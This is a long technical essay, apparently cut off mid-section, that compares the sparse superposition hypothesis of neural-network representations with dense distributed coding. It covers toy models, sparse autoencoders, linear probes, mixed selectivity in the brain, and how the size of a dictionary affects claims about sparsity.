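# Dense distributed coding as a rival to the sparse superposition hypothesis

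## What the sparse superposition hypothesis claims

According to the sparse superposition hypothesis, the internal state of a neural network, and of a language model in particular, is at any given moment a sum of a few items from a very large stock, much as a short sentence uses a few words from a large vocabulary. Each item represents one property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. According to the rival view, dense distributed coding, many underlying variables are active on a typical input. If so, no short list of parts describes the state, even where a simple test can detect a particular property in it.

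### From neurons to directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of d numbers called its activation vector, where d is the width of the layer. The width is 512 in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small research models.

Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and the numbers in such a layer are its neurons. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Some neurons have a clear meaning on their own, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

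There is even less reason to study single numbers in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that no operation there singles out individual coordinates. If we scrambled the coordinates with an invertible matrix and undid the scrambling in the weights that follow, the model would behave the same.

Researchers therefore look at directions in the d-dimensional space, each of which is a particular mixture of coordinates. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Such analogies hold less consistently than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known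 set of embeddings, solved 75% of them on an early test and under 30% on a larger one.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from these cases. It holds that a feature, meaning a property of the input or a variable of the computation, is a direction in activation space, and that the strength of the feature is a coefficient along that direction. In symbols,

x ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

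where x is the activation vector, fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is its strength on this input, m is the number of features and b is a constant offset. Only the step from features to activation vector has to be linear. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text.

### Four separate claims

The sparse superposition hypothesis adds three claims to linearity, which gives four in all:

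- Features are linear. Each contributes its direction multiplied by its strength, and the contributions add up.
- Few features are active at once. At most k of the m strengths differ from zero on any one input, and k is much smaller than m.
- Features outnumber dimensions, so m is larger than d and the directions have to overlap. This is superposition proper.
- Each feature is a self-contained unit that a person can understand.

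Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build a theory on linearity, sparsity and having more features than dimensions. In their example, a good representation of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" should reveal that the text is about tennis, names two particular players, describes a championship match, places it in England and reports a decisive win. These are only a few of an enormous number of possible features.

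Linearity on its own is a weak claim. Any list of d numbers is a weighted sum of d perpendicular directions, and principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, can find such a sum for any data. The equation is informative only if the strengths match independently named properties or the sum has few terms. Linearity also does not require every feature to be one-dimensional. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), distinguishes the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling. He regards the second as the deeper property, and a two-dimensional feature could still have it.

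Features can be linear and sparse without superposition. If m is no larger than d, each feature can have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Individual neurons may still respond to several features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two features stored on two neurons and rotate the code by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe another way this can happen. Suppose an on-off neuron serves four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. Polysemantic neurons, which superposition was meant to explain,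 are therefore not proof of it.

When there are more features than dimensions and the features aren't sparse, different combinations of features can land on the same point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions, placing red, green and blue in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red (one third red and nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue). If at most two of the three colours may be present, each point corresponds to exactly one colour, but salmon and white are excluded. Features with overlapping directions can be read only if there is some restriction on which combinations occur, and under the hypothesis that restriction is sparsity.

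Peng and colleagues prove a result suggesting that linearity and sparsity together make features into units. They assume that a dictionary (a stock of directions, called atoms) rebuilds every activation vector exactly from at most k atoms, that the atoms are sufficiently independent of one another, and that the features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. Then any other exact dictionary of the same size and sparsity contains the same atoms in a different order. No exact dictionary works with a smaller k, and one with fewer atoms in total must use at least twice as many at once on some inputs. The intuition is that speakers could save a word by coining "sidewalktree" for a common view from the window, but would then need a clumsy phrase for a tree standing alone. The theorem assumes that an exact sparse decomposition exists and, as Peng and colleagues say, does not prove that language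 models have one.

Uniqueness would not make an atom intelligible either. Discussing his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith treats linearity and the intelligibility of single features as logically independent, since every part of a representation might correspond to an understandable feature in a format more complicated than a linear one. It is just as conceivable that linear atoms would match no human concept.

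Papers often group several of these claims under one name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis", defines a linear representation by directions alone. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) includes sparsity and a surplus of features in its definition of the same hypothesis. Lee and colleagues credit Smith with distinguishing the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from the weak form, that some are. There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, but it does not settle whether the sparse superposition hypothesis is true.

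### The toy model of 2022

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would learn superposition in training. They made artificial inputs in which each number plays the part of one feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the simplest case the network has to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then rebuild them. A matrix W does the squeezing, and its columns are the feature directions. The same matrix, transposed, does the rebuilding, followed by a bias and a ReLU:

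output = ReLU(WᵀWa + b)

Here a is the list of feature strengths and b is now the output bias. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance the researchers assign to each feature.

When all five features are active all the time, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. As the features become sparser, it stores more of them in directions that overlap. In a larger version, with twenty features in five dimensions, overlap first appears as antipodal pairs, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions, and later as more elaborate arrangements. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. A network without the ReLU keeps only as many of the most important features as it has dimensions, however sparse the data.

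Suppose the directions in the pentagon have length 1 and one feature is active with strength 1. Reading along its own direction gives 1, reading along the two neighbouring directions gives about 0.31 each, and reading along the two far directions gives about −0.81 each. The four false readings are interference. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero without changing the correct reading. A small negative bias reduces the positive ones but also lowers the correct reading, so the network lengthens its vectors to compensate.

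When two or more features are active, the interference adds up and this simple filter begins to fail. Sparsity makes this rare. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, only one is active in about 90% of the cases where any are. The network can therefore represent three extra features whenever they matter, with only occasional interference.

The demonstration is clean because the researchers chose the features and made them sparse. It shows that superposition can arise in training when the underlying features are sparse, but it doesn't show that the variables inside a language model are sparse. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

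### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case in full. Two independent features, a₁ and a₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer has one dimension and stores them as an antipodal pair, so the activation is x = a₁ − a₂.

A linear decoder estimates a₁ by multiplying x by a constant and adding another constant. a₁ and a₂ contribute equally to the variance of x, so the squared correlation between a₁ and x is ½. The best linear decoder therefore explains half of the variance of a₁ for every value of p, which means that making the features rarer does not help.

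A ReLU decoder reads a₁ as ReLU(x) and a₂ as ReLU(−x). It is right when neither feature is active and right when only one is. When both are active they cancel, x is 0, and the decoder wrongly reports that both are absent. This happens with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.1 the share is 89%, at p = 0.01 it is 99%, and it approaches 100% as p approaches zero.

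The alternative is to store a₁ perfectly and discard a₂. If the decoder always reports a₂ as absent, its expected squared error is p, compared with a total of 2p² for the antipodal code, so sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. In a fairer baseline, the decoder outputs the average value of a₂, which lowers that threshold to one third.

"Linear" in the name of the hypothesis thus refers to how features enter the activation vector. A linear map may still fail to recover them. In this example, both features are present and nearly perfectly recoverable, but a linear test would give each a mediocre score.

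### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the features

In a toy model the feature directions can simply be looked up in W. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and researchers have to estimate them from activation vectors. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of strengths, one for each of its units, which are known as latents:

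a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, which is the equation of the hypothesis again, with learned directions as the atoms. Training adjusts the weights W_enc, the offsets b and c, and the atoms so as to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and the researcher sets λ to trade accuracy against sparsity. Very long atoms would keep the penalty low by allowing very small strengths. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by holding the atoms to a fixed length. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest latents on each input. Researchers don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should find.

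Older sparse coding methods search for the best short sum separately for each vector. The encoder replaces that search with a single pass, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the resulting code may be worse than the best one available. Bricken and colleagues saw some merit in the weaker method because a very powerful search might find structure that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an encoder resembles the model's own layers.

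Bricken and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A dictionary trained on a second model, which had a different random initialization, contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. The neuron most similar to the Arabic latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked such examples because they were easy to analyze.

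Cunningham and colleagues scored many latents automatically. A language model wrote a description of each latent from sample texts, then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Latents scored higher on average than neurons, random directions or the components found by two classical decomposition methods. But the scores were modest, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five latents in one layer, and the latents' advantage nearly vanished in the last layer. They conclude that a scalable method can resolve superposition.

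That conclusion draws on several kinds of evidence. Accurate reconstruction from few latents suggests that the activations are sparsely decomposable. A good description suggests that a latent is intelligible, but only an intervention, such as removing the Arabic latent, tests whether the model uses it. Even with all this evidence, Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can also learn different latents, which gives some reason for caution.

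### Why the hypothesis appealed

The hypothesis was attractive partly for practical reasons. The space of possible activation vectors grows exponentially with the width of the layer, and Bricken and colleagues saw no way to survey it unless it splits into parts that people can understand one at a time. A list of such parts would also let researchers monitor a model for a worrying feature, or change its behaviour by turning a feature up or down. In the best-known case, raising the activity of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet steered the model's output towards the bridge.

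There were also theoretical reasons for the hypothesis. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of weighted sums, and a later neuron can use one to read a feature stored along a direction. Sparsity seems plausible because almost everything a model knows is irrelevant to any given sentence. Superposition explains how a layer of limited width could hold so much, since the number of features it can store may far exceed d if few are active together.

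The linear part of the hypothesis also survived an early challenge. Linear classifiers had been used to predict the colour of pieces from the activations of a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, but they reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues instead used linear classifiers to predict whether a piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The apparent nonlinearity had come from a poor choice of feature. The episode may also show a weakness, because a hypothesis is hard to refute if researchers can redefine its features after a failure.

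Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. A substantial fraction of the work they surveyed assumed the hypothesis without testing it, and used it to justify linear classifiers, sparse autoencoders and steering.

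## What makes a code dense, distributed or compositional

The sparse superposition hypothesis and its rival both describe distributed codes, so the term "distributed" does not distinguish them. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the classic definition in *Distributed Representations*. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity, whereas a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, and each element takes part in the patterns of many entities. Five sparse features that share two neurons meet this definition, and so do a dozen variables that all change from one input to the next and each involve every neuron.

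Hinton and colleagues valued distributed codes largely because their patterns can overlap. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections that lead out of its chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern is similar, the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. The same effect between unrelated items is interference. Perpendicular patterns would remove both the interference and the useful generalisation. In the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues, overlap only causes interference, because the features are unrelated. In a code built from shared parts, overlap can record what two things have in common.

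### Four codes for coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four example codes for coloured shapes, ranging from local to highly distributed. Olah (2023) argues in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, that these codes do not lie on a single scale. All four use neurons that are either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 coloured shapes to represent.

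The local code has 16 neurons, one for each combination, and a green square turns on exactly one of them. This uses more neurons than necessary, but two objects can be present at once without confusion, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out any set of objects with a weighted sum and a threshold. For instance, it can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles.

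The semi-local code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, so a green square turns on two. The next layer can no longer make the selection just described. The sum would have to exceed the threshold for each wanted object but not for either unwanted one. But the two pairs have equal totals, because each pair uses the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once. The code also cannot distinguish a red circle beside a blue square from a blue circle beside a red square, since both scenes turn on the same four neurons. Role-filler codes, which tie each property to the object that has it, are one remedy.

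The highly distributed code gives each of the 16 objects its own pattern on just four on-off neurons, which have 16 possible patterns. The patterns are assigned arbitrarily, so those for a green square and a green circle may have nothing in common. There are 65,536 ways to divide 16 objects into two groups. A single threshold neuron can make all of these divisions from the local code, but only 1,882 of them from the four neurons of the distributed code. Olah notes that a linear probe cannot in general pick out a colour or a shape from such a code, and that the code cannot represent intermediate objects such as a purple square with rounded corners.

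Thorpe's semi-distributed code represents each colour and each shape with a few neurons. For example, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. If four neurons, A to D, were used only for colour and each colour had its own pair, they could represent six colours, compared with four in the semi-local code. This works as long as only one colour is present, because the pairs AB and CD together turn on the same neurons as AC and BD.

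A linear probe can detect "red" in the local code by adding up the four neurons for red objects. Olah nonetheless thinks we shouldn't regard the code as having a feature for red, because its only units are for combinations such as red circles and red squares.

### Composition against superposition

Olah sorts the four codes by two strategies, composition and superposition. A compositional code represents a whole by combining representations of its parts according to a fixed rule, as the semi-local code does with a colour and a shape. The four-neuron code uses superposition alone, applied to whole objects, and the semi-distributed code uses some of both. In his view, the two strategies compete for the same space.

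A layer of d on-off neurons has 2^d possible states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n states, so n can be at most d, or ten features for ten neurons. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, each needs a single state, so the layer can distinguish 2^d features, or 1,024 for ten neurons, although a later layer will need a nonlinear function to retrieve them.

A network can use both strategies when only some combinations of features occur. Suppose there are 1,000 features, with exactly ten active on each input. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, so specifying one takes about 78 bits, compared with 1,000 bits if any combination of features could occur. For k active features out of m, Shi and colleagues put the requirement on the order of k log₂(m/k) bits when features are sparse. The combinations that never occur leave what Olah calls "holes", which a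 network can use to store other features.

The count is exact for on-off neurons, but real activations are graded, and a graded value can carry more than one bit. Let a single neuron hold x = a₁ + 2a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are each 0 or 1. The four combinations give the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so both features can be recovered from one dimension in any combination. A threshold at 1.5 reads a₂, but no single threshold reads a₁, because a₁ is 1 when x is 1 or 3. Composition and superposition can therefore coexist if activations are precise enough and later layers can read them nonlinearly, but they compete if later layers read linearly or noise blurs neighbouring values. Shi and colleagues therefore treat precision as a separate resource: at a given width and precision, rearranging the feature directions doesn't increase the number of states a layer can distinguish.

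Thorpe's four-neuron code, which some writers call "dense" and Olah describes as maximal superposition, represents exactly one of its 16 items on any input. Counted by items, it is as sparse as a code can be, so it is not the rival to the sparse superposition hypothesis. The rival lies at the other end of the trade-off, where many variables combine freely and there is little room for extra ones. Neuroscientists often use "dense" differently, for codes in which about half of the neurons are active on average. That usage counts neurons, and rotating the axes can change how many are active without changing which items are present. For example, a suitably rotated local code has every neuron active for each item, even though only one item is present at a time.

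### Why neurons may mix without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition in at least three ways.

The features may simply lie at an angle to the neurons, as in the rotated two-feature code of Shi and colleagues. Training need not line features up with neurons even when the layer has room. The pressure to do so comes largely from inputs on which two features are active together, and such inputs are rare when features are sparse. A network can also have a good reason to mix. To multiply two numbers x and y, a layer of ReLU neurons can use the identity

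xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with straight-line pieces. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find neurons that respond to a large value of either. Yet the problem has only two dimensions, and nothing is in superposition. One could reply that x + y and x − y are the natural features here, in which case the neurons only look mixed to someone who expects x and y.

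Features may also be nonlinear, meaning that their strength is not given by the coefficient of a fixed direction. Examples include curved features and directions whose meaning changes with context. There is some evidence for nonlinear codes in the image classifier InceptionV1, where multiplying one layer's activations by a constant changes what later layers represent. If features were only directions, rescaling would change their strength but not which features were present. The result may not apply to language models, which usually normalise the length of the activation vector before each layer processes it.

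In the most extreme case, a network combines bits without having features in any useful sense. It could store its input much as a computer memory does and extract whichever bits it needs. Theorists use such constructions to prove how much a network of a given size can memorise. A list of the network's features would need an entry for each of exponentially many bit patterns. Training is unlikely to produce these constructions in pure form, because they often need weights far too large or too small for ordinary numerical precision. A network that has to memorise a large amount of unstructured data might conceivably learn something similar, and current methods could not cleanly distinguish it from other sources of polysemantic neurons.

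None of this shows that superposition is rare. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. They also cite a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that casts doubt on the original observation. The texts that most strongly activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a neuron. A researcher who looks only at top examples may therefore see one meaning or several without learning much about how the network stores anything.

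### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have found neurons of this sort in animals and call this mixed selectivity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues studied it in the prefrontal cortex in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). Single neurons there respond to mixtures of task aspects. The mixing is linear if a neuron's response to a combination equals the sum of its responses to the parts. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity* defines the nonlinear kind as an interaction between variables, which no such sum can reproduce.

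The most familiar example in that paper is the "grandmother" cell, which fires for one combination of properties, such as female, actress and blonde-haired, but not for any of them alone.

Nonlinear mixing lets later neurons divide task conditions in more ways using a linear readout. Two on-off variables, such as which of two pictures an animal sees and which of two rules it must follow, give four conditions and 16 ways to divide them into two groups. If every neuron responds to one variable or adds the two up, the four conditions form the corners of a flat parallelogram, and a straight line can make 14 of the 16 divisions. The other two group opposite corners together. Adding a neuron that fires only for one picture under one rule moves one corner out of the parallelogram's plane, and a flat cut through the resulting three-dimensional space can make all 16 divisions. Rigotti and colleagues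 estimated how many dimensions the recorded activity occupied across task conditions. As Shi and colleagues recount, the estimate reached its maximum once resampling had enlarged the population. The estimate for a simulated population of single-variable neurons with matched noise stayed below that maximum.

Later studies disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that it helps unreliable neurons transmit information reliably, and describe it as almost always present to some degree in the sensory, decision-making and motor areas where researchers have observed it. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only a limited amount in two cortical areas, with more in the prefrontal one. Mixing can also make the separate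 stimuli harder to recover. In a model by Orhan and Ma, which Shi and colleagues review, it did so more than halving the neurons' gain did.

Mixed selectivity is a property of neurons, whereas density, as the rival view means it, is a property of the underlying variables. A rotation can create or remove linear mixing without changing how many variables are non-zero. Nonlinear mixing can even occur with extreme sparsity, as in a population made up entirely of grandmother cells, which is Thorpe's local code. The brain experiments do resemble the rival view in one respect, because every task variable has a value on every trial, whereas a sparse feature is usually absent.

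### The rival view, stated exactly

Whether a code counts as dense can depend on how we describe its variables. We can describe the semi-local code as dense, with two variables, colour and shape, that both have a value whenever an object is present. We can also describe the same activations as sparse, with eight yes-or-no features, of which two are true. A definition of the rival therefore has to rule out a sparse redescription as well as count active variables.

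As a claim about one layer, dense distributed coding has three parts:

- There are n factors z₁, …, zₙ, meaning variables that vary independently of one another, and a linear map reads each of them well. For every i there are weights wᵢ and a constant cᵢ such that wᵢ·x + cᵢ ≈ zᵢ.
- On a typical input, a large share of the factors are non-zero at once.
- No dictionary of reasonable size rebuilds the activation vectors accurately from a few atoms per input.

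The first part concerns which properties can be read linearly, and a supporter of the sparse hypothesis could accept it for many of them. The disagreement is over the third part, which nobody can test without fixing a dictionary size, a permitted error and a number of atoms. All three parts could hold even if the model did not use the factors. A layer could also combine the two kinds of code, with some factors that are always active and many features that are usually absent.

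### Twelve factors and the size of the dictionary

A small example shows how much depends on the size of the dictionary. Take 12 independent factors, each equal to +1 or −1 with the same probability. Each has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others, so the activation vector is

x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z₁₂f₁₂

All 12 factors are non-zero on every input. There is no superposition, and the dot product of x with fᵢ is exactly zᵢ. The first two parts of the definition hold fully.

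A sparse dictionary still exists. If we divide the 12 factors into b equal blocks, each block has 12/b factors and 2^(12/b) possible sign patterns. If we make each pattern an atom, any activation vector is exactly a sum of b atoms, one from each block, and the dictionary has b × 2^(12/b) atoms.

| Blocks (b) | Factors per block | Atoms in dictionary | Active atoms per input | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
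| 1 | 12 | 4,096 | 1 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 6 | 128 | 2 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 4 | 6.93 |
| 6 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 8.49 |
| 12 | 1 | 24 | 12 | 12.00 |

A standard sparse autoencoder penalises the sum of the strengths, called the L1 norm. The pattern in one block has length √(12/b). If its atom has length 1, the atom's strength must be √(12/b), so b active atoms give an L1 norm of b × √(12/b) = √(12b). No dictionary of unit-length atoms can give an L1 norm below √12, the length of x, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. The dictionary of whole combinations reaches that minimum.

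Every dictionary in the table reconstructs the activations perfectly, so the penalty alone determines which one is preferred, and it is lower when atoms represent whole combinations. The dictionary of true factors has the highest penalty. A dictionary of pairs is the same size, with 24 atoms, but has a lower penalty because only half as many need to be active.

If an autoencoder's constant offset represents the state in which every factor is −1, then 12 atoms are enough, one for each factor, and six are active on average. The average L1 penalty is still 12. The number of non-zero variables therefore depends partly on which state we treat as zero.

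*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a smaller case with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two per input. A larger one might learn all nine combinations and use one per input. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, that sparsity favours a latent for "red triangle" over separate latents for "red" and "triangle", even if the network treats colour and shape independently. They add that the problem worsens as the dictionary grows, because a larger one has more room for combinations.

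*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* was an early attempt to demonstrate this effect, using a toy network with two hidden dimensions and data made of composed features. In the comments, Lawrence Chan objected that the true features of the first dataset were not the ones its makers had intended. One of the makers agreed and conceded that the autoencoder was not really learning composed features there. The exchange shows that researchers can be wrong about which variables a dataset contains even when they made it themselves.

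In the 12-factor example, fewer active atoms do not shorten the description. There are 4,096 equally likely activation vectors, so identifying one takes 12 bits with any of these dictionaries. Those bits can specify one choice among 4,096 atoms, two choices among 64 atoms at six bits each, or 12 choices between two atoms at one bit each. The expression k log₂(m/k), where m is now the number of atoms, equals exactly 12 in every row of the table.

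Uniqueness doesn't identify the factors either. If strengths can be negative, a combination and its opposite can share an atom, so 2,048 atoms are enough to represent each input with one active atom. The activation vectors lie on 2,048 lines through the origin, and any dictionary that represents each input with one atom must have an atom on each line. Apart from the length and sign of its atoms, this dictionary is therefore the only one of its size and sparsity, much as in the theorem of Peng and colleagues, yet none of its atoms is a factor.

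The dictionaries do differ on new data. If some combination of the 12 factors never occurs in training, nothing in training leads an autoencoder to learn an atom for it, so a dictionary of whole combinations will fail to reconstruct that combination when it appears. A dictionary of single factors will reconstruct it exactly, provided both signs of every factor occurred in training.

Giving each whole combination of factors its own atom also becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 latents, and 18 factors already have 262,144 combinations. At that scale, a dictionary can still make a dense code look much sparser by splitting the factors into blocks and using one atom for each combination within a block. With 100 factors, eight blocks of 12 or 13 factors need only 49,152 atoms, and eight are active per input.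 With 1,000 factors, which would fit in a layer of Pythia-410M, a block dictionary of at most 131,072 atoms still has nearly 100 active per input.

A better dictionary of 131,072 atoms couldn't reduce the number of active atoms very far. Any 75 atoms can build at most 2^75 of the 2^1000 possible activation vectors, and there aren't enough different sets of 75 to cover them all. An exact dictionary of this size therefore needs more than 75 active atoms on some inputs, so the 1,000-factor code satisfies the third part of the definition at this size if "a few" means 75 or fewer.

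The same reasoning applies to the small example, where the 12-factor code needs two active atoms per input if the dictionary has 128 atoms. With 24 atoms, two active atoms are not enough, because the 276 possible pairs cover at most 1,104 of the 4,096 vectors. A claim that activations are sparse is therefore incomplete unless it gives the dictionary size.

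## What a linear probe can and cannot show

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on activation vectors to predict a property named in advance. A successful probe shows that some weighted sum of the d activations tracks the property, but not that the model builds its activation vectors from that property. For example, a probe can read "red" from Thorpe's local code, although Olah argues that the code has no feature for it.

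A probe can pick out any other group of objects in that code as well as it picks out the red ones, and most of those groups are meaningless. The same holds for any linearly independent activation vectors, because a linear map can assign them any values. A probe trained on d examples or fewer can therefore usually fit any labels. Researchers guard against this by testing probes on new examples, but in the local code new examples repeat the same 16 patterns, so a probe for a meaningless group also passes the test.

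### Readability in random networks

A network can make properties readable without having learned anything. Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, studied this for pairs of on-off features. Each neuron in their construction adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs zero unless at least two of those inputs are on. To read whether features A and B are both on, one averages the neurons connected to both.

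Suppose each neuron connects to each input with a probability of one in ten, and three inputs are on. If A and B are both on, the neurons connected to both have an average output of about 1.1. If A is on and B is off, the average is 0.2, because some of these neurons also connect to one of the other two active inputs. If both are off, the average is about 0.03. A threshold of one half separates the first case from the others. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and with 10,000 neurons about 100 connect to any given pair, which is enough for the threshold to work on nearly every combination of inputs. So the layer has far more readable pairs than neurons, even though it was not trained to compute any of them.

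Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active inputs out of m, a width that grows only as a power of log m is enough to read every pair on every permitted input. The theorem has little practical force at realistic sizes because the power is the eighth. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is already about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. The proof also constructs the readout weights from knowledge of the network, so it doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on a limited sample would find them. The theorem also requires inputs that are clearly readable. Hänni and colleagues give a case in which two features are only weakly readable and no single layer can make their conjunction linearly separable.

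Even so, the result changes how to interpret a successful probe. If a probe finds "French and about food" in a language model, the model may have computed that conjunction for a purpose, or the conjunction may be a by-product of the nonlinearity. Running the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture would give a baseline, but only an intervention could show that the trained model uses the conjunction.

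### A ceiling on linear reading

A layer can have a huge number of readable properties, but a linear map can recover only a limited number of unrelated quantities from it. If m features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, a linear map from d activations explains at most d/m of their variance, averaged across the features.

A linear map can always convert the activation vector into d uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. The share of a feature's variance that the best linear probe explains is the sum of the feature's squared correlations with these coordinates. Because the m features are uncorrelated with each other, their squared correlations with any one coordinate add up to at most 1. The total over all d coordinates is therefore at most d, so linear probes explain at most d/m of a feature's variance on average. This limit holds even if the layer encodes the features nonlinearly.

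The ceiling is 50% for the antipodal pair (two features in one dimension), as Shi and colleagues found, and 40% for the pentagon. The best linear map reaches the ceiling in both cases, but reading each feature along its own direction does much worse. Shi and colleagues show that when unit-length directions are spread evenly, the error of this simpler method is m/d times the smallest possible linear error. For the pentagon, the simpler method's error is 1.5 times the total variance, so always guessing the average would be more accurate.

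If a linear probe must explain at least 90% of the variance in every factor of a dense code, a layer of width 512 can hold at most 568 independent factors. The limit is 517 at 99% and 512 at 100%. A similar limit applies when probes classify yes-or-no factors instead of estimating their values. Each linear classifier cuts the space of activations in two. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three independent yes-or-no factors have eight combinations. Whenever n is larger than d, n cuts through d dimensions give fewer than 2ⁿ regions, so at least one combination will be misread. A dense code that the next layer reads linearly and without error can therefore hold at most d independent factors.

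The ceiling on explained variance also applies to sparse features, but they can still be detected perfectly. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 features is on at a time, and each has a direction of length 1 in a layer of width 100. Suppose also that every pair of directions has a dot product below one half, as random directions usually will. The dot product of the layer's activation with a feature's direction is then 1 when that feature is on and less than one half when another is, so a threshold detects every feature without error. Yet a linear regression explains only about 10% of the features' variance, because the typical interference, about 0.1, is larger than the standard deviation of a feature that is on once in a thousand cases, about 0.03. The same layer can therefore give a poor regression score and a perfect classification score, and neither is misleading if one knows how rare the feature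 is.

### Representing a feature and reading it

When features are sparse, a layer can represent more of them than it has dimensions, and how many more depends on how later layers read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that earlier papers often treated as one. Linear representation is the claim that the activation vector x is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature has a probe wᵢ whose reading wᵢ·x is within a tolerance ε of the feature's true strength aᵢ.

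They then ask how wide the layer must be if at most k of the m strengths are non-zero. They may choose the directions and probes together, as favourably as possible, but the same choice must work for every set of k features.

If the decoder can be nonlinear, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every strength exactly, given suitable directions. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder picks the list of strengths with the smallest L1 norm among all those that reproduce x exactly.

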